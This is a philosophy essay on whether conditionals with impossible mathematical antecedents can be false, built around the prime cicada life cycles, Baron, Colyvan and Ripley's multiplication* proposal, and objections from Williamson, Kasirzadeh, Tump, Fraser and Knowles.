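# "How Mathematics Can Make a Difference": counterfactuals about impossible mathematics, in explanation and in decision theory

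## Mathematical explanation and conditionals with impossible antecedents

An extra-mathematical explanation explains a physical fact partly by a purely mathematical fact. Philosophers first became interested in these explanations while debating whether numbers exist. If science cannot explain some physical fact without numbers, that seems to be a reason to believe in them. A separate question is how a fact about numbers could explain anything physical, since numbers do not cause anything. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) propose that a mathematical fact can explain a physical fact in much the way a cause does, by making a difference to it, meaning that the physical fact would have been different if the mathematics had been different.

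Mathematics could not have been otherwise, so the proposal requires conditionals that start from an impossibility, some of them true and others false. On the standard theory, however, all such conditionals are true. Decision theorists encounter the same kind of conditional when they ask what would happen if a fixed mathematical function gave a different output.

### The cicadas

The usual example is the periodical cicada of North America, which spends 13 or 17 years underground as a larva, depending on the subspecies, and then emerges briefly as an adult. Both numbers are prime, and biologists wondered why. The philosopher Alan Baker sets out the answer in *Mathematical Explanation in Science* (2009). An organism with a periodic life cycle does better if it seldom coincides with other periodic organisms, either predators or a rival subspecies with which it would produce badly timed offspring.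 Number theory shows that prime periods coincide with nearby and lower periods less often than non-prime ones do. So periodic organisms are likely to evolve prime periods, and if biology limits cicadas to a certain range of periods, they will probably evolve a prime period within that range. Baker's range is 14 to 18 years, in which the only prime is 17. Baron and colleagues use 12 to 18, which includes both actual life cycles.

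If a cicada and a predator emerge in the same year, the number of years until they next meet is the least common multiple of their cycle lengths. This equals the product of the two lengths if they share no factor above 1, and is smaller otherwise. Baron and colleagues' model includes predators on 2-year and 3-year cycles, for which the gaps are as follows:

| Cicada cycle (years) | Years between meetings with a 2-year predator | Years between meetings with a 3-year predator |
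|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 |

A 13-year cicada meets the 2-year predator at every second emergence and the 3-year predator at every third. A 16-year cicada meets the 3-year predator only once every 48 years, but it meets the 2-year predator every time it emerges. Counting both predators, a 17-year cicada has about five meetings a century, a 13-year cicada has between six and seven, and a 16-year cicada, the next best, has just over eight. The predators are an assumption of the model, which Baron and colleagues themselves call extremely simplified. They use it as an example of how the mathematics enters, so the biology need not be right in detail.

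One might doubt that the explanation needs primeness. Baker reports a suggestion from Juha Saatsi that we could show 13 to be a good length without mentioning primes, by laying 13-unit sticks end to end beside sticks of some other length, seeing how far the rows run before they line up, and repeating this for the other lengths. Baker answers that separate demonstrations for 13 and 17 would leave it a coincidence that both are prime, and would predict nothing about other species or other ranges. That seems a good reason to prefer the number-theoretic explanation, but it leaves open what the explaining consists in, which is what the counterfactual theory is supposed to account for.

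### Explanation as making a difference

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something were different. In the simplest form of the counterfactual theory of explanation, C explains E if both hold and E would not have held had C not held. The idea comes from work on causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates it with Suzy, who breaks a window by throwing a rock while Billy ties his shoes. The window would not have broken without Suzy's throw, but Billy's tying his shoes made no difference. Philosophers now generally agree that this simple analysis of causation needs refinement, but it remains the usual starting point.

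The idea is not restricted to causes. James Woodward, whose 2003 account of causal explanation is the model for most later versions, remarked that causal and non-causal explanations both answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska (2020), in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation*, identify two requirements that current versions share. First, the explaining facts must allow one to infer the fact explained, or at least raise its probability. Second, the fact explained must depend counterfactually on the explaining facts. The cicada explanation meets the first requirement fairly easily but has difficulty with the second.

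Baron and colleagues evaluate a counterfactual in three steps, which they take to be common to all the theories on offer. They hold some facts fixed, "twiddle" the fact named in the antecedent (that is, suppose it changed), and see how the change affects whatever was left free. For example, to evaluate "if Suzy had not thrown the rock, the bottle would not have broken", one holds fixed the past up to just before the throw, supposes that Suzy keeps hold of the rock, and follows events forward to find that no rock arrives and the bottle stays whole.

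The first step requires choosing which facts to hold fixed. If we also hold the actual future fixed, the bottle ends up in pieces whatever Suzy does. If we hold her throw fixed, we cannot consistently suppose that she didn't throw. The right choice depends on the context and the purpose of the question, and Baron and colleagues offer no general rule for making it.

For the cicadas, the theory needs a conditional such as "if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles". Evaluating it means holding the ecology fixed, supposing that 13 has extra factors, and asking whether a 13-year cycle would still be a good way to avoid predators. This requires an altered multiplication and a link between numbers and lengths of time, and both raise problems. But the antecedent is already a problem, because thirteen objects cannot be divided into equal groups of more than one and fewer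 than thirteen, and no change in the laws of physics or the history of life would make that possible. If 13 is prime, it is necessarily prime. The conditional is therefore a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true, and specifically a countermathematical, because the impossibility is mathematical.

Baron and colleagues reject the suggestion that the antecedent is really about language and describes a situation in which the numeral "13" names some other number. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of the primes. When they wrote, mathematicians could ask what would follow if it were true and what would follow if it were false. One of those suppositions was impossible, though nobody knew which, and neither question was about changing what the words "Riemann hypothesis" mean. They respond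 to the deeper worry that nobody can even entertain an impossibility by saying that people plainly do, a reply they themselves describe as flatfooted.

### Why the standard semantics makes every counterpossible true

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 developed the account of counterfactuals that is still most popular among philosophers. It ranks possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, by how close they are to the actual world. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds at all the closest worlds where A holds. For example, "If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have survived" is true because the bottle survives in the closest worlds where she does not throw.

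If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A holds. Then C holds at all of them, whatever C is, because there are no exceptions, just as every unicorn in a garden without unicorns is white. Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is therefore trivially true. Non-vacuists hold that some are false.

Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, shows that the truth of all counterpossibles follows from much less than the details of Lewis's or Stalnaker's system. The argument assumes only that the truth of a counterfactual is determined by two sets: the possible worlds where the antecedent holds, and those among them where the consequent also holds. If the antecedent is impossible, both sets are empty whatever the consequent, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. That value is "true", because "if A were so, A would be so" should be true for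 every A, including impossible ones.

If all conditionals with impossible antecedents ("counterpossibles") are true, the account of explanation fails. "If 13 were not prime, the cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles" would be true, but so would "if 13 were not prime, the cicadas would still have 13-year life cycles". "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, the cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles" would also be true. Every mathematical truth would then pass the test for explaining every physical fact. Anyone who thinks that the primeness of 13 explains the cicadas' life cycles and that Fermat's Last Theorem does not must accept that some counterpossibles are false.

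### Williamson's case for vacuism

Williamson defends vacuism partly with the argument just given, that it follows from a simple and uniform theory. He sees no reason why "if" should have come to behave differently in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible. He also argues that the apparent counterexamples fail on reflection. In one case from his 2007 book, someone has answered "11" when asked what 5 + 7 is. It seems clearly true that if 5 + 7 were 13, this person would still have got the sum wrong, and false that he would have got it right.

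But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, because taking one away from a term takes one away from the sum. By the same step, 5 + 5 would be 11, and so on down to 5 + 0, which would be 6. So 5 would be 6, and subtracting 1 from both sides five times would make 0 equal to 1. The person gave 0 right answers. If 0 were 1, he would also have given 1 right answer, so he would have got the sum right. The supposedly false conditional therefore has an argument behind it, though a longer one than the argument for its rival.

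Williamson's best evidence, I think most readers will agree, comes from ordinary mathematical proof.

 

To prove that there is no largest prime, we can suppose that p is the largest and consider p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite, because it is bigger than p. These conditionals have the same impossible antecedent and contradictory consequents, and the proof needs both. A theory that allows false counterpossibles by denying that suppositions always carry their logical consequences with them risks not counting both conditionals as true.

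Many counterpossibles still sound false. Williamson discusses a pair that goes back to Daniel Nolan, a leading non-vacuist. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. If he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would surely not have cared, and the claim that they would have cared seems false. Williamson explains this impression by a rule of thumb that leads people to reject "if A, then not B" once they accept "if A, then B". The rule works whenever A is possible, which is nearly always, so people have no occasion to notice that it fails when A is impossible. In the Hobbes case, people picture a man busy in his study, see that distant children would not care, and reject the opposite conditional without considering that the construction is impossible.

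He draws a comparison with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but which logicians have learned to count as true, since there are no dolphins in Oxford. He adds that non-vacuists must also admit exceptions to the rule of thumb, because if it were both raining and not raining, it would be raining and it would also not be raining.

The same diagnosis applies to the cicadas. One supposes that 13 is composite, infers that 13-year cicadas would meet more predators, and rejects the claim that they would have kept their life cycle. On Williamson's view, people would be inclined to reject that claim even if it were true, so the intuition cannot settle the matter by itself. The diagnosis cannot settle it either, because we can conclude that a rule that is reliable nearly everywhere fails here only if there are independent grounds for vacuism. The case for vacuism therefore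 depends on the simplicity of the semantics and on the mathematical proofs.

### What non-vacuists reply

Baron and colleagues reply that the arithmetical argument holds too much fixed. In the version they consider, 5 + 7 is 13 but also still 12, so 12 is 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. They compare this to reasoning about John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. It would be silly to argue that if he had worn his blue jacket, it would have been green because he wore the green one, and so blue would be green. If John had worn the blue jacket, he would not have been wearing the green one. Likewise, if 5 + 7 were 13, it would not also be 12.

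This refutes the version they state. Williamson's own version is harder to refute, because it relies on a general rule about how sums change when their terms change, not on the fact that 5 + 7 is 12. Blocking it requires giving up that rule in at least some cases, and general rules are usually the last thing people give up in a counterfactual. Baron and colleagues themselves give the laws of nature priority when they decide what to hold fixed in the physical world. They concede that it is less clear in arithmetic than in the jacket case what would have to change, but they maintain that this means only more decisions, or harder ones, and not a difference in kind. That position is coherent, but the jacket case gives it little support.

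A non-vacuist must also explain what makes a counterpossible false. The simplest account, which Nolan developed in 1997, keeps the closest-worlds picture and adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at all the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. In the closest world where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, geometry is different, but South American children are much as they actually were and do not care. It is therefore true that they would not have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, and false that they would have.

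Using impossible worlds raises new questions about closeness, such as whether a world where 13 has two extra factors is closer than one where multiplication breaks down altogether. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose ranking impossible worlds partly by counting the sentences in them that conflict with background facts. Williamson objects that this count gives no useful measure when there are infinitely many such sentences. He also objects that worlds built from sentences make counterfactuals sensitive to names. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so "if Hesperus exploded tonight" and "if Phosphorus exploded tonight" ought to have the same consequences, but an impossible world can contain a sentence about Hesperus and lack the matching sentence about Phosphorus. This is especially awkward for a theory of explanation, since the names we use should presumably not affect whether one fact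 depends on another.

Non-vacuists can account for the proofs by appealing to context, which affects whether ordinary counterfactuals are true as well. In Quine's example of Caesar in command in Korea, it is true that he would have used the atom bomb if the subject is his ruthlessness, and that he would have used catapults if it is his weaponry. When speakers want to find out what follows from a supposition, they hold logic and the rest of mathematics fixed, so a valid inference gives a true conditional. In that context, both conditionals about p! + 1 are true, and so is the one about getting the sum right. They may still be false when someone asks a different sort of question, such as what an insect's life cycle depends on. On this view, the argument from 5 + 7 = 13 changes the context along the way, so its conclusion does not contradict what the speaker first meant.

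Williamson objects that this appeal to context could be used to resist any deductive argument. He adds that if context could stop us from holding arithmetic fixed, it should do so in the proof about the largest prime, where holding arithmetic fixed leads to a contradiction, yet the proof remains compelling. This second objection is not very strong, because the speaker in such a proof wants to reach a contradiction and so has no reason to avoid one. The first is stronger, because an appeal to context is convincing only if one can say, for a given question, what the context holds fixed and why.

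Reutlinger and colleagues searched 20 mathematical texts, counting an anthology of 17 essays as one, for sentences of the form "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". They found 42, with 21 in the anthology, 14 in textbooks and lecture notes, and 7 in research papers. Some are counterpossibles. For instance, Deshouillers and colleagues wrote in 1997 that if the primes up to 10⁸ were uniformly distributed, "which they are not", about 88.52% of the even numbers would fall outside a set used in their computer search.

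Vacuists can accept nearly all of this. They agree that mathematicians utter counterpossibles and that the ones in proofs are true, and counting utterances cannot show that any counterpossible is false. The example of the primes is stronger evidence against vacuism than the count, because it is odd to calculate a figure to four decimal places if every figure would have made the sentence true. A vacuist can reply, much as Williamson does about other counterpossibles, that the calculation makes the sentence worth asserting but has no bearing on its truth. Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that mathematicians reason in this way, and they allow that one might reconstruct the practice without such conditionals.

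Baron and colleagues assume non-vacuism and do not try to settle the dispute, which remains open. They note that Lewis's and Stalnaker's semantics will not work, but they offer none of their own and refer the reader to a list of others that might. They also take it for granted that the conditionals about cicadas that the explanation needs are true and that certain similar ones are false. They then ask what one would have to hold fixed to get that result.

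## Changing the factors of 13

"If 13 were not prime" leaves open what 13 would be like instead. Baron and colleagues therefore use a more definite supposition, that 13 has the factors 2 and 6 in addition to 1 and 13. This requires 2 × 6 to be 13, which contradicts the fact that 2 × 6 is 12. Other contradictions follow. Halving both sides of 2 × 6 = 13 gives 1 × 6 = 6½, but 1 × 6 is 6. Every multiple of 13 would also need to have 6 as a factor, but 26 does not.

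One could tolerate these contradictions by switching to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Logicians have used such logics to develop precise inconsistent theories of mathematics. Baron and colleagues prefer to keep ordinary logic and give up some of the arithmetic.

### Multiplication*

"How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" proposes a "surgical strike" on 13, which changes its factors and leaves the rest of mathematics alone as far as possible. The method is trial and error. We suppose that 13 has the new factors and hold some portion of number theory fixed. If a contradiction results, we hold less fixed and try again, until we reach a maximal amount, meaning one to which nothing more could be added without a contradiction. If there are several maximal amounts, we choose according to our interests, which the context of the question settles.

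Baron and colleagues skip the steps for the cicadas and give the outcome, an operation that they call multiplication*. It agrees with ordinary multiplication except for the inputs 2 and 6:

- a ×* b = 13 if a and b are 2 and 6, in either order;
- a ×* b = a × b in every other case.

This operation is consistent because it gives each pair of ordinary numbers exactly one result, so the statements that describe it are all true of something and cannot contradict one another. It gives 13 the factors 1, 2, 6 and 13, as required. It also removes 2 and 6 from the factors of 12, leaving 1, 3, 4 and 12.

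Baron and colleagues write that multiplication* "will preserve the same theorems as multiplication", apart from whatever disruption comes with changing the factors of 13. That disruption is considerable, because multiplication* breaks the rule a × (b + 1) = a × b + a, which expresses ordinary multiplication as repeated addition. For example, 2 ×* 5 + 2 is 12, but 2 ×* 6 is 13. The rule fails again at the next step, since 2 ×* 6 + 2 is 15 but 2 ×* 7 is 14.

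Associativity, the rule that moving the brackets doesn't change a product, also fails. (2 ×* 2) ×* 3 is 4 ×* 3, which is 12, while 2 ×* (2 ×* 3) is 2 ×* 6, which is 13. This failure also removes the problem about 26. Ordinarily, a factor of a number's factor is also a factor of that number, but this depends on associativity. Without it, 6 can be a factor of 13, and 13 a factor of 26, even though 6 is not a factor of 26.

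If addition stays the same, any operation that differs from multiplication anywhere must break the rule about repeated addition or the rule a × 0 = 0. Together, these two rules determine every product, because one can start from 0 and keep adding a.

### Changing addition instead

One could also keep the rule about repeated addition and change the sums. By that rule, 2 × 6 is 2 × 5 + 2, or 10 + 2, so if 10 + 2 were 13, 2 × 6 would also be 13. But this would break the matching rule for addition, a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. Since 10 + 1 is 11, that rule makes 10 + 2 the number after 11, which is 12.

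| | Ordinary arithmetic | With multiplication* | With 10 + 2 = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 times 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 times 7 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 times 8 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| Is 17 prime? | yes | yes | no |

In the last column the rule for multiplication holds everywhere, so the extra 1 carries over into every later multiple of 2, and all the odd numbers from 13 upwards become composite. The even numbers from 12 upwards stay composite, because 12 is still 6 + 6, 14 is still 7 + 7, and so on, so the largest prime would be 11. One could limit the change by keeping 2 × 7 equal to 14, but then the rule for multiplication fails at that point, because 13 + 2 is 15.

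Neither change is obviously smaller. Multiplication* alters a single product (counting 2 × 6 and 6 × 2 as one), whereas the change to addition alters one sum and infinitely many products. But each change breaks only one step-by-step rule, and only in a few places. Multiplication* breaks the rule for products at 2 × 6 and 2 × 7 and, because the change holds in either order, at 6 × 2 and 6 × 3. The change to addition breaks the rule for sums at 10 + 2 and 10 + 3. Trial and error will not decide between them, so the choice depends on one's interests. Multiplication* suits someone who wants to isolate 13, because it leaves 17 prime. Someone whose question depends on repeated addition has a reason to prefer the change to addition.

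If we suppose only that 13 is not prime, there are still more ways to change its factors. In *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, Kasirzadeh (2021) suggests a case in which 13's only factor is 1, so 13 is not even a factor of itself. This removes one factor, whereas Baron and colleagues add two, so by a simple count it is closer to actual arithmetic. She argues that it would also reverse the verdict about the cicadas, and she suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication* because it gives the verdict they wanted.

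### Kasirzadeh's derivation of 12 = 13

Her main objection is that multiplication* leads to a contradiction after all. It matches ordinary multiplication except in the one special case, so 2 ×* 3 = 6, 2 ×* 2 = 4 and 3 ×* 4 = 12. Replacing 6 by 2 ×* 3 in 2 ×* 6 = 13 gives 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 13. Replacing 4 by 2 ×* 2 in 3 ×* 4 = 12 gives 2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 12, so 12 = 13.

Kasirzadeh considers and rejects three ways to avoid the problem. Forbidding the replacement of equals by equals would severely limit mathematics, and Baron and colleagues themselves need such replacements to distinguish the two operations. Removing 12 from the numbers would leave a gap in a sequence that is defined step by step. Denying that 2 ×* 3 is 6, or that 2 ×* 2 is 4, would leave a sequence that hardly belongs to actual mathematics.

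The derivation assumes associativity, which she does not consider giving up. With the brackets restored, the product that equals 13 is 2 ×* (2 ×* 3), and the product that equals 12 is (2 ×* 2) ×* 3. Leaving the brackets out assumes that these products are equal, but they are not equal under multiplication*, so no contradiction follows.

Kasirzadeh's broader complaint still holds, because it does not depend on the contradiction. The fundamental theorem of arithmetic says that every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way. She points out that 12 and 13 now both have the prime factors 2, 2 and 3. Strictly speaking, each number still has only one collection of prime factors, but the same collection can now have more than one product, so a number's prime factors no longer determine the number. She also asks what becomes of Goldbach's conjecture, that every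 even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If we change addition instead, the conjecture is false, since no two primes up to 11 add up to more than 22.

Kasirzadeh concludes that the surgical strike has become a "doomsday attack" on number theory. For multiplication*, that is an exaggeration, because all but one of the individual products are unchanged. But number theory consists largely of general rules, and several of the most basic ones no longer hold, so the damage extends well beyond 13.

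A paraconsistent logic might let us keep the rules and accept that 2 × 6 is both 12 and 13, but Kasirzadeh doubts that this would help. A logic that tolerates some contradictions need not tolerate all of them, and somebody would have to show that "13 is prime and not prime" is among the harmless ones. Even then, a fact must be true to explain anything, and it is unclear what to say about a fact that is both true and false in the imagined case.

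She discusses the early calculus, which mathematicians used successfully although it was inconsistent. To find the derivative of x², they divided (x + ε)² − x² by ε, which requires that ε is not 0, and then dropped ε from the result, 2x + ε, as if it were 0. This worked because they were careful about where they used each assumption, and it does not show that every inconsistency is usable. These reasonable doubts do not affect the 2017 proposal, which keeps ordinary logic, but they matter to anyone who would accept contradictions to keep the features of ordinary multiplication that multiplication* lacks.

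### Which facts may give way

Baron and colleagues anticipate the worry that removing one contradiction would only produce more, until hardly any arithmetic was left. They reply that we need to remove only the contradictions relevant to the conditional. When we suppose that Suzy did not throw the rock, we set aside whether her arm still moved, or whether she willed it to move and it stayed put. They add in a note that the contradictions about multiplication may not be relevant to the cicadas.

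This comparison is weaker than it looks. Suzy could have decided not to throw, and that story is consistent whether or not anyone spells it out. But in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, including that the cicadas keep their life cycle, so it cannot be ignored. Multiplication* is already consistent, so Baron and colleagues need the reply only to show that the broken rules do not matter, which is harder. A predator that returns every two years does so in years 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is repeated addition, so the rule that fails seems about as relevant to the cicadas as any rule could be.

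In a later paper, *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), Baron, Colyvan and Ripley extend the theory to explanations of one mathematical fact by another and give more guidance on what to hold fixed. Kasirzadeh reports that they separate the facts that the altered fact depends on ("upstream") from the facts that depend on it ("downstream"). They hold fixed as many general upstream principles as possible and let the downstream facts change.

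Kasirzadeh answers that 2, 3 and 4 come before 12 and 13 in the sequence of numbers, so her derivation of 12 = 13 uses upstream facts and still goes through. The derivation has more force here than it had against multiplication* alone, because associativity is a very general principle. If it counts as upstream and stays fixed, the brackets make no difference and 12 = 13 follows. One can reply that associativity cannot be held fixed here and must be given up. But some other general principle could be given up instead, and the distinction between upstream and downstream does not determine which.

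Kasirzadeh also tests the proposal on an example from the 2020 paper. The product of any three consecutive whole numbers above 0 is divisible by 6, because at least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. She evaluates the conditional that if some three consecutive numbers included no even number, their product would not be divisible by 6. She takes 503, 504 and 505 and supposes that none of them is even. She counts 504 = 252 × 2 as upstream and holds it fixed. Then 252 × 2 is not even, so neither 252 nor 2 is divisible by 2, which is absurd for 2. A defender of the proposal could introduce yet another multiplication, on which 252 times 2 is not 504, but Kasirzadeh expects the same problems to return.

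The absurdity comes from holding the wrong thing fixed. Being even is just being a multiple of 2, so holding 504 = 252 × 2 fixed while supposing that 504 is not even is like holding Suzy's throw fixed while supposing that she did not throw.

The new multiplication is a difficulty, though. Suppose we change only the product of 252 and 2, in the style of multiplication*. Then 504 is still 84 × 6, so it is divisible by 6 without being even, and the product of the three numbers is still divisible by 6. The conditional is therefore false. To make it true, Baron and colleagues rely on the general rule that a product is even only if one of its factors is, and keeping that rule means changing a great many individual products. This reverses their approach to the cicada case, where they give up general rules to save individual products.

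### Whether the altered number is still 13

Even if the change is consistent, it might not be a change to 13. The metalinguistic worry is that the supposition is really about the numeral "13" rather than the number. Baron and colleagues note that this worry is in tension with the charge of contradiction. If only the words changed, there would be no contradiction to remove. They replied that people could suppose that the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, was true or that it was false without thinking about words, although one of these suppositions was impossible.

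Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found while working with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. So the impossible supposition is that the Riemann hypothesis is false.

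I think most readers would say that the argument survives as an argument about people in 2017, because what they were supposing then cannot depend on a proof that nobody had yet found. But one could always object that people who do not know whether a claim is true are only considering how things might turn out, not supposing that a known truth had been otherwise. The proof allows a better test, because a mathematician who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true can now ask how the primes would have been distributed if it had been false. This still seems to be a question about the primes and not about words. Someone who finds the question unintelligible will not be persuaded, but they will already have rejected the question about 13.

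This leaves the problem of how we can still be talking about 13 when we suppose it to be so different. Baron and colleagues point out that the same problem arises for people. When we suppose that Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister of Australia, had never held the office, why is the supposition about him rather than somebody else with his name? Philosophers have given two kinds of answer. One is that the person in the imagined case is similar to Turnbull, with the same looks and a similar political record. Numbers can be similar too. If 17 were composite, it would still come between 16 and 18 and still be the number of the Star in a tarot deck. The other answer, from Saul Kripke, is that we simply stipulate whom we are talking about. Baron and colleagues see no reason why we could not do the same for a number.

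Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, objects that the change alters the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. Whether this is right depends on what belongs to the structure. The usual Dedekind-Peano axioms describe a sequence that starts at 0, in which every number has exactly one successor, no two numbers share a successor, and counting up from 0 reaches every number. Multiplication does not appear in these axioms, and replacing it with multiplication* leaves them all true. On that description, 13 is still the same number, because it is still thirteen steps from 0.

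Counting up from 0 is also a natural way to identify a number. Heylen writes in *The epistemic significance of numerals* that several prominent philosophers hold that numerals of this kind, unlike other names for numbers, are closely tied to knowledge of the numbers themselves.

But this defence brings back the metalinguistic worry, now about multiplication. Once we have the sequence, the rules for repeated addition fix what multiplication is. Multiplication* is a different operation that already exists on the ordinary numbers, and 13 is still prime. To suppose that 13 has new factors, we must therefore suppose that multiplication itself behaves like multiplication*. We then need a reason to think that this supposition is about multiplication and not about another operation with the same name. Baron and colleagues could again appeal to similarity, since the two operations agree almost everywhere,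 or to stipulation. If multiplication is instead part of the structure, changing it puts 13 in a different structure, and Tump's objection still applies.

Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, argues that if the composite "13" is a different number in a different structure, the conditional does not show that anything depends on 13. If it is the same number, its identity does not come from its distinctive mathematical properties, and Fraser asks where it does come from. One possible answer is that 13 has an essence that persists through the change, but he sees no way to find out what a number's essence is. The obvious candidates are the properties we use to define the number, and he thinks that making those essential would rule out supposing that 13 is composite. He also thinks there are good reasons to resist the idea that a number has some core independent of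 all its properties.

The point about definitions seems too quick. If we define 13 as the successor of 12, its being prime follows from the definition together with facts about multiplication, but isn't part of the definition. One can hold that a thing's essence doesn't include everything that follows from what it is. Baron and colleagues similarly doubt that all of a number's mathematical properties are essential to it. Still, on this view we mainly imagine changing multiplication, and 13 becomes composite as a result, whereas the explanation of the cicadas was supposed to rest on a fact about 13.

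## From numbers to cicadas: does the physical fact depend on the mathematical one?

A change in arithmetic has no consequences for insects unless something links numbers to the physical world. Baron and colleagues link the two with a morphism, a mapping that carries structure from one system to another. Theirs maps the natural numbers to lengths of time in years and preserves their order, so 12 years is shorter than 13 years just as 12 is less than 13. A morphism need not preserve all structure, but the more it preserves, the more the physical system has to change when the mathematics changes.

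In the second half of their method, we keep this morphism fixed, alter the arithmetic, and ask how lengths of time would have to differ to preserve the morphism. The rest works as in an ordinary counterfactual.

We can't hold every link between numbers and the world fixed. Baron and colleagues imagine a change to arithmetic that makes the inverse square law behave like an inverse cube law. Galaxies would not form, so there would be no cicadas. They therefore hold fixed only the link between numbers and cicada life cycles in years, and let the others break.

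### Four test conditionals

"How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" tests the method on four conditionals. Two are meant to be false, because if every change to a number affected the cicadas, the theory would not show that primeness matters.

| Supposition | Would the cicadas then lack … | Verdict on the conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 13 also has the factors 2 and 6 | 13-year life cycles? | True |
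| 17 also has the factors 2 and 6 | 17-year life cycles? | True |
| 12 also has the factors 5 and 7 | 13-year life cycles? | False |
| 13 also has the factors 19 and 23 | 13-year life cycles? | False |

"How Mathematics Can Make a Difference" gives 13 the factors 2 and 6 by using multiplication*, on which 2 times 6 is 13. Intervals of time have to change to match, so a 13-year interval divides into six two-year segments or two six-year segments. A 13-year cicada would then overlap with predators on 2-year and 6-year cycles, and 13 years would no longer be a good life-cycle length to evolve. The same reasoning applies to 17. If 12 had the factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cicada would meet more kinds of predator, but 13 would be as good as before. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, only predators with 19-year or 23-year cycles would make a difference, and ecological limits rule them out.

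### Counting the predators' years

We can check the verdict about 13, 2 and 6 by counting years. Suppose that the cicadas and a 2-year predator emerge together in year 0. Since multiplication* does not change addition, the predator still emerges in years 10, 12 and 14 and misses year 13. The 13-year cicadas first meet it again in year 26, as they do now. A 6-year predator emerges in years 12 and 18, so it also misses year 13. So nothing changes for the cicadas, and by this count the conditional is false. The conditional about 17 is also false, since the 2-year predator emerges in years 16 and 18. All four conditionals would have the same truth value, and the method would not distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't.

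We could restore the verdict by insisting that the morphism carries the altered divisibility, so that six two-year segments fill 13 years. But if addition is unchanged, six two-year segments laid end to end make 12 years, so the morphism cannot carry addition as well. Baron and colleagues give no reason for preferring divisibility to addition. It is also hard to picture what would happen to the insects. In *A Scheme Foiled*, Povich describes worlds in which entire years appear or disappear at certain times, which he regards as physically but not mathematically impossible. An extra year during the predator's sixth wait would bring it out in year 13 even if 13 were still prime.

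The other way is to change addition, so that 10 + 2 is 13. The predator then emerges in year 10, in year 13 as required, and in every odd year after that. The 13-year cicadas meet it in years 13 and 39 but not in year 26, so in the long run they meet it no more often than before. Cicadas with even cycle lengths never meet it. The conditional is therefore true, because 14-year and 16-year cycles would now be better than 13-year ones, but Baron and colleagues give a different reason. The 17-year cicadas would also lose their advantage, so the change is no longer confined to 13. Tump also finds the link between the antecedent and the consequent problematic.

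Kasirzadeh objects to the verdict about 19 and 23. She argues that the conditional is false only because ecological limits exclude predators with such long cycles, so the verdict does not come from tracing the effects of the mathematical change. This objection seems unfair, because ordinary counterfactuals also depend on background facts. For example, whether the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw depends on whether anyone else was throwing rocks.

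Her point about the limits themselves is better. If 23-year intervals fit into 13 years, an insect that can live for 13 years can presumably live for 23, so the ecological limit might move and the conditional might be true. To prevent this, the morphism must keep 23 years longer than 13 years while also fitting 23-year intervals inside 13-year ones, which is impossible for real lengths of time.

Kasirzadeh's case in which 13 has only the factor 1 raises a different problem. A 13-year cycle would be at least as good for avoiding predators as it is now, so making 13 non-prime is not enough to change the outcome. A defender can reply that the cycle works because 13 shares no factor above 1 with the predators' cycle lengths, and that this would still be true. This is reasonable, but it means that primeness matters only because it guarantees the lack of shared factors.

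### Holding the morphism fixed

Knowles (2021), in *Platonic Relations and Mathematical Explanations*, objects to holding the morphism fixed at all, arguing that a structure-preserving mapping is only a similarity. His fingers map onto his toes, but this is no reason to think he would have nine toes if he had nine fingers, because losing a finger would just end the similarity.

He compares this with a fragile cup that he almost drops on a tiled floor. When we judge that the cup would have smashed, we assume that the floor would still have been hard. We assume this because we have good reason to think that failing to catch a cup does not soften floors, not because we want to reach the conclusion that the cup smashes. In the numbers case, we have good reason to think that the morphism would break.

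When we test whether one thing depends on another, we cannot hold fixed whatever we like, because we could then simply stipulate that the two vary together. Knowles supposes that his shirt and socks are both red. If we hold fixed that they match, then the socks would not have been red if the shirt had not been red, but the shirt does not explain the colour of the socks. Fraser gives the same example with shoes and credits the point to Knowles and the philosopher Marc Lange.

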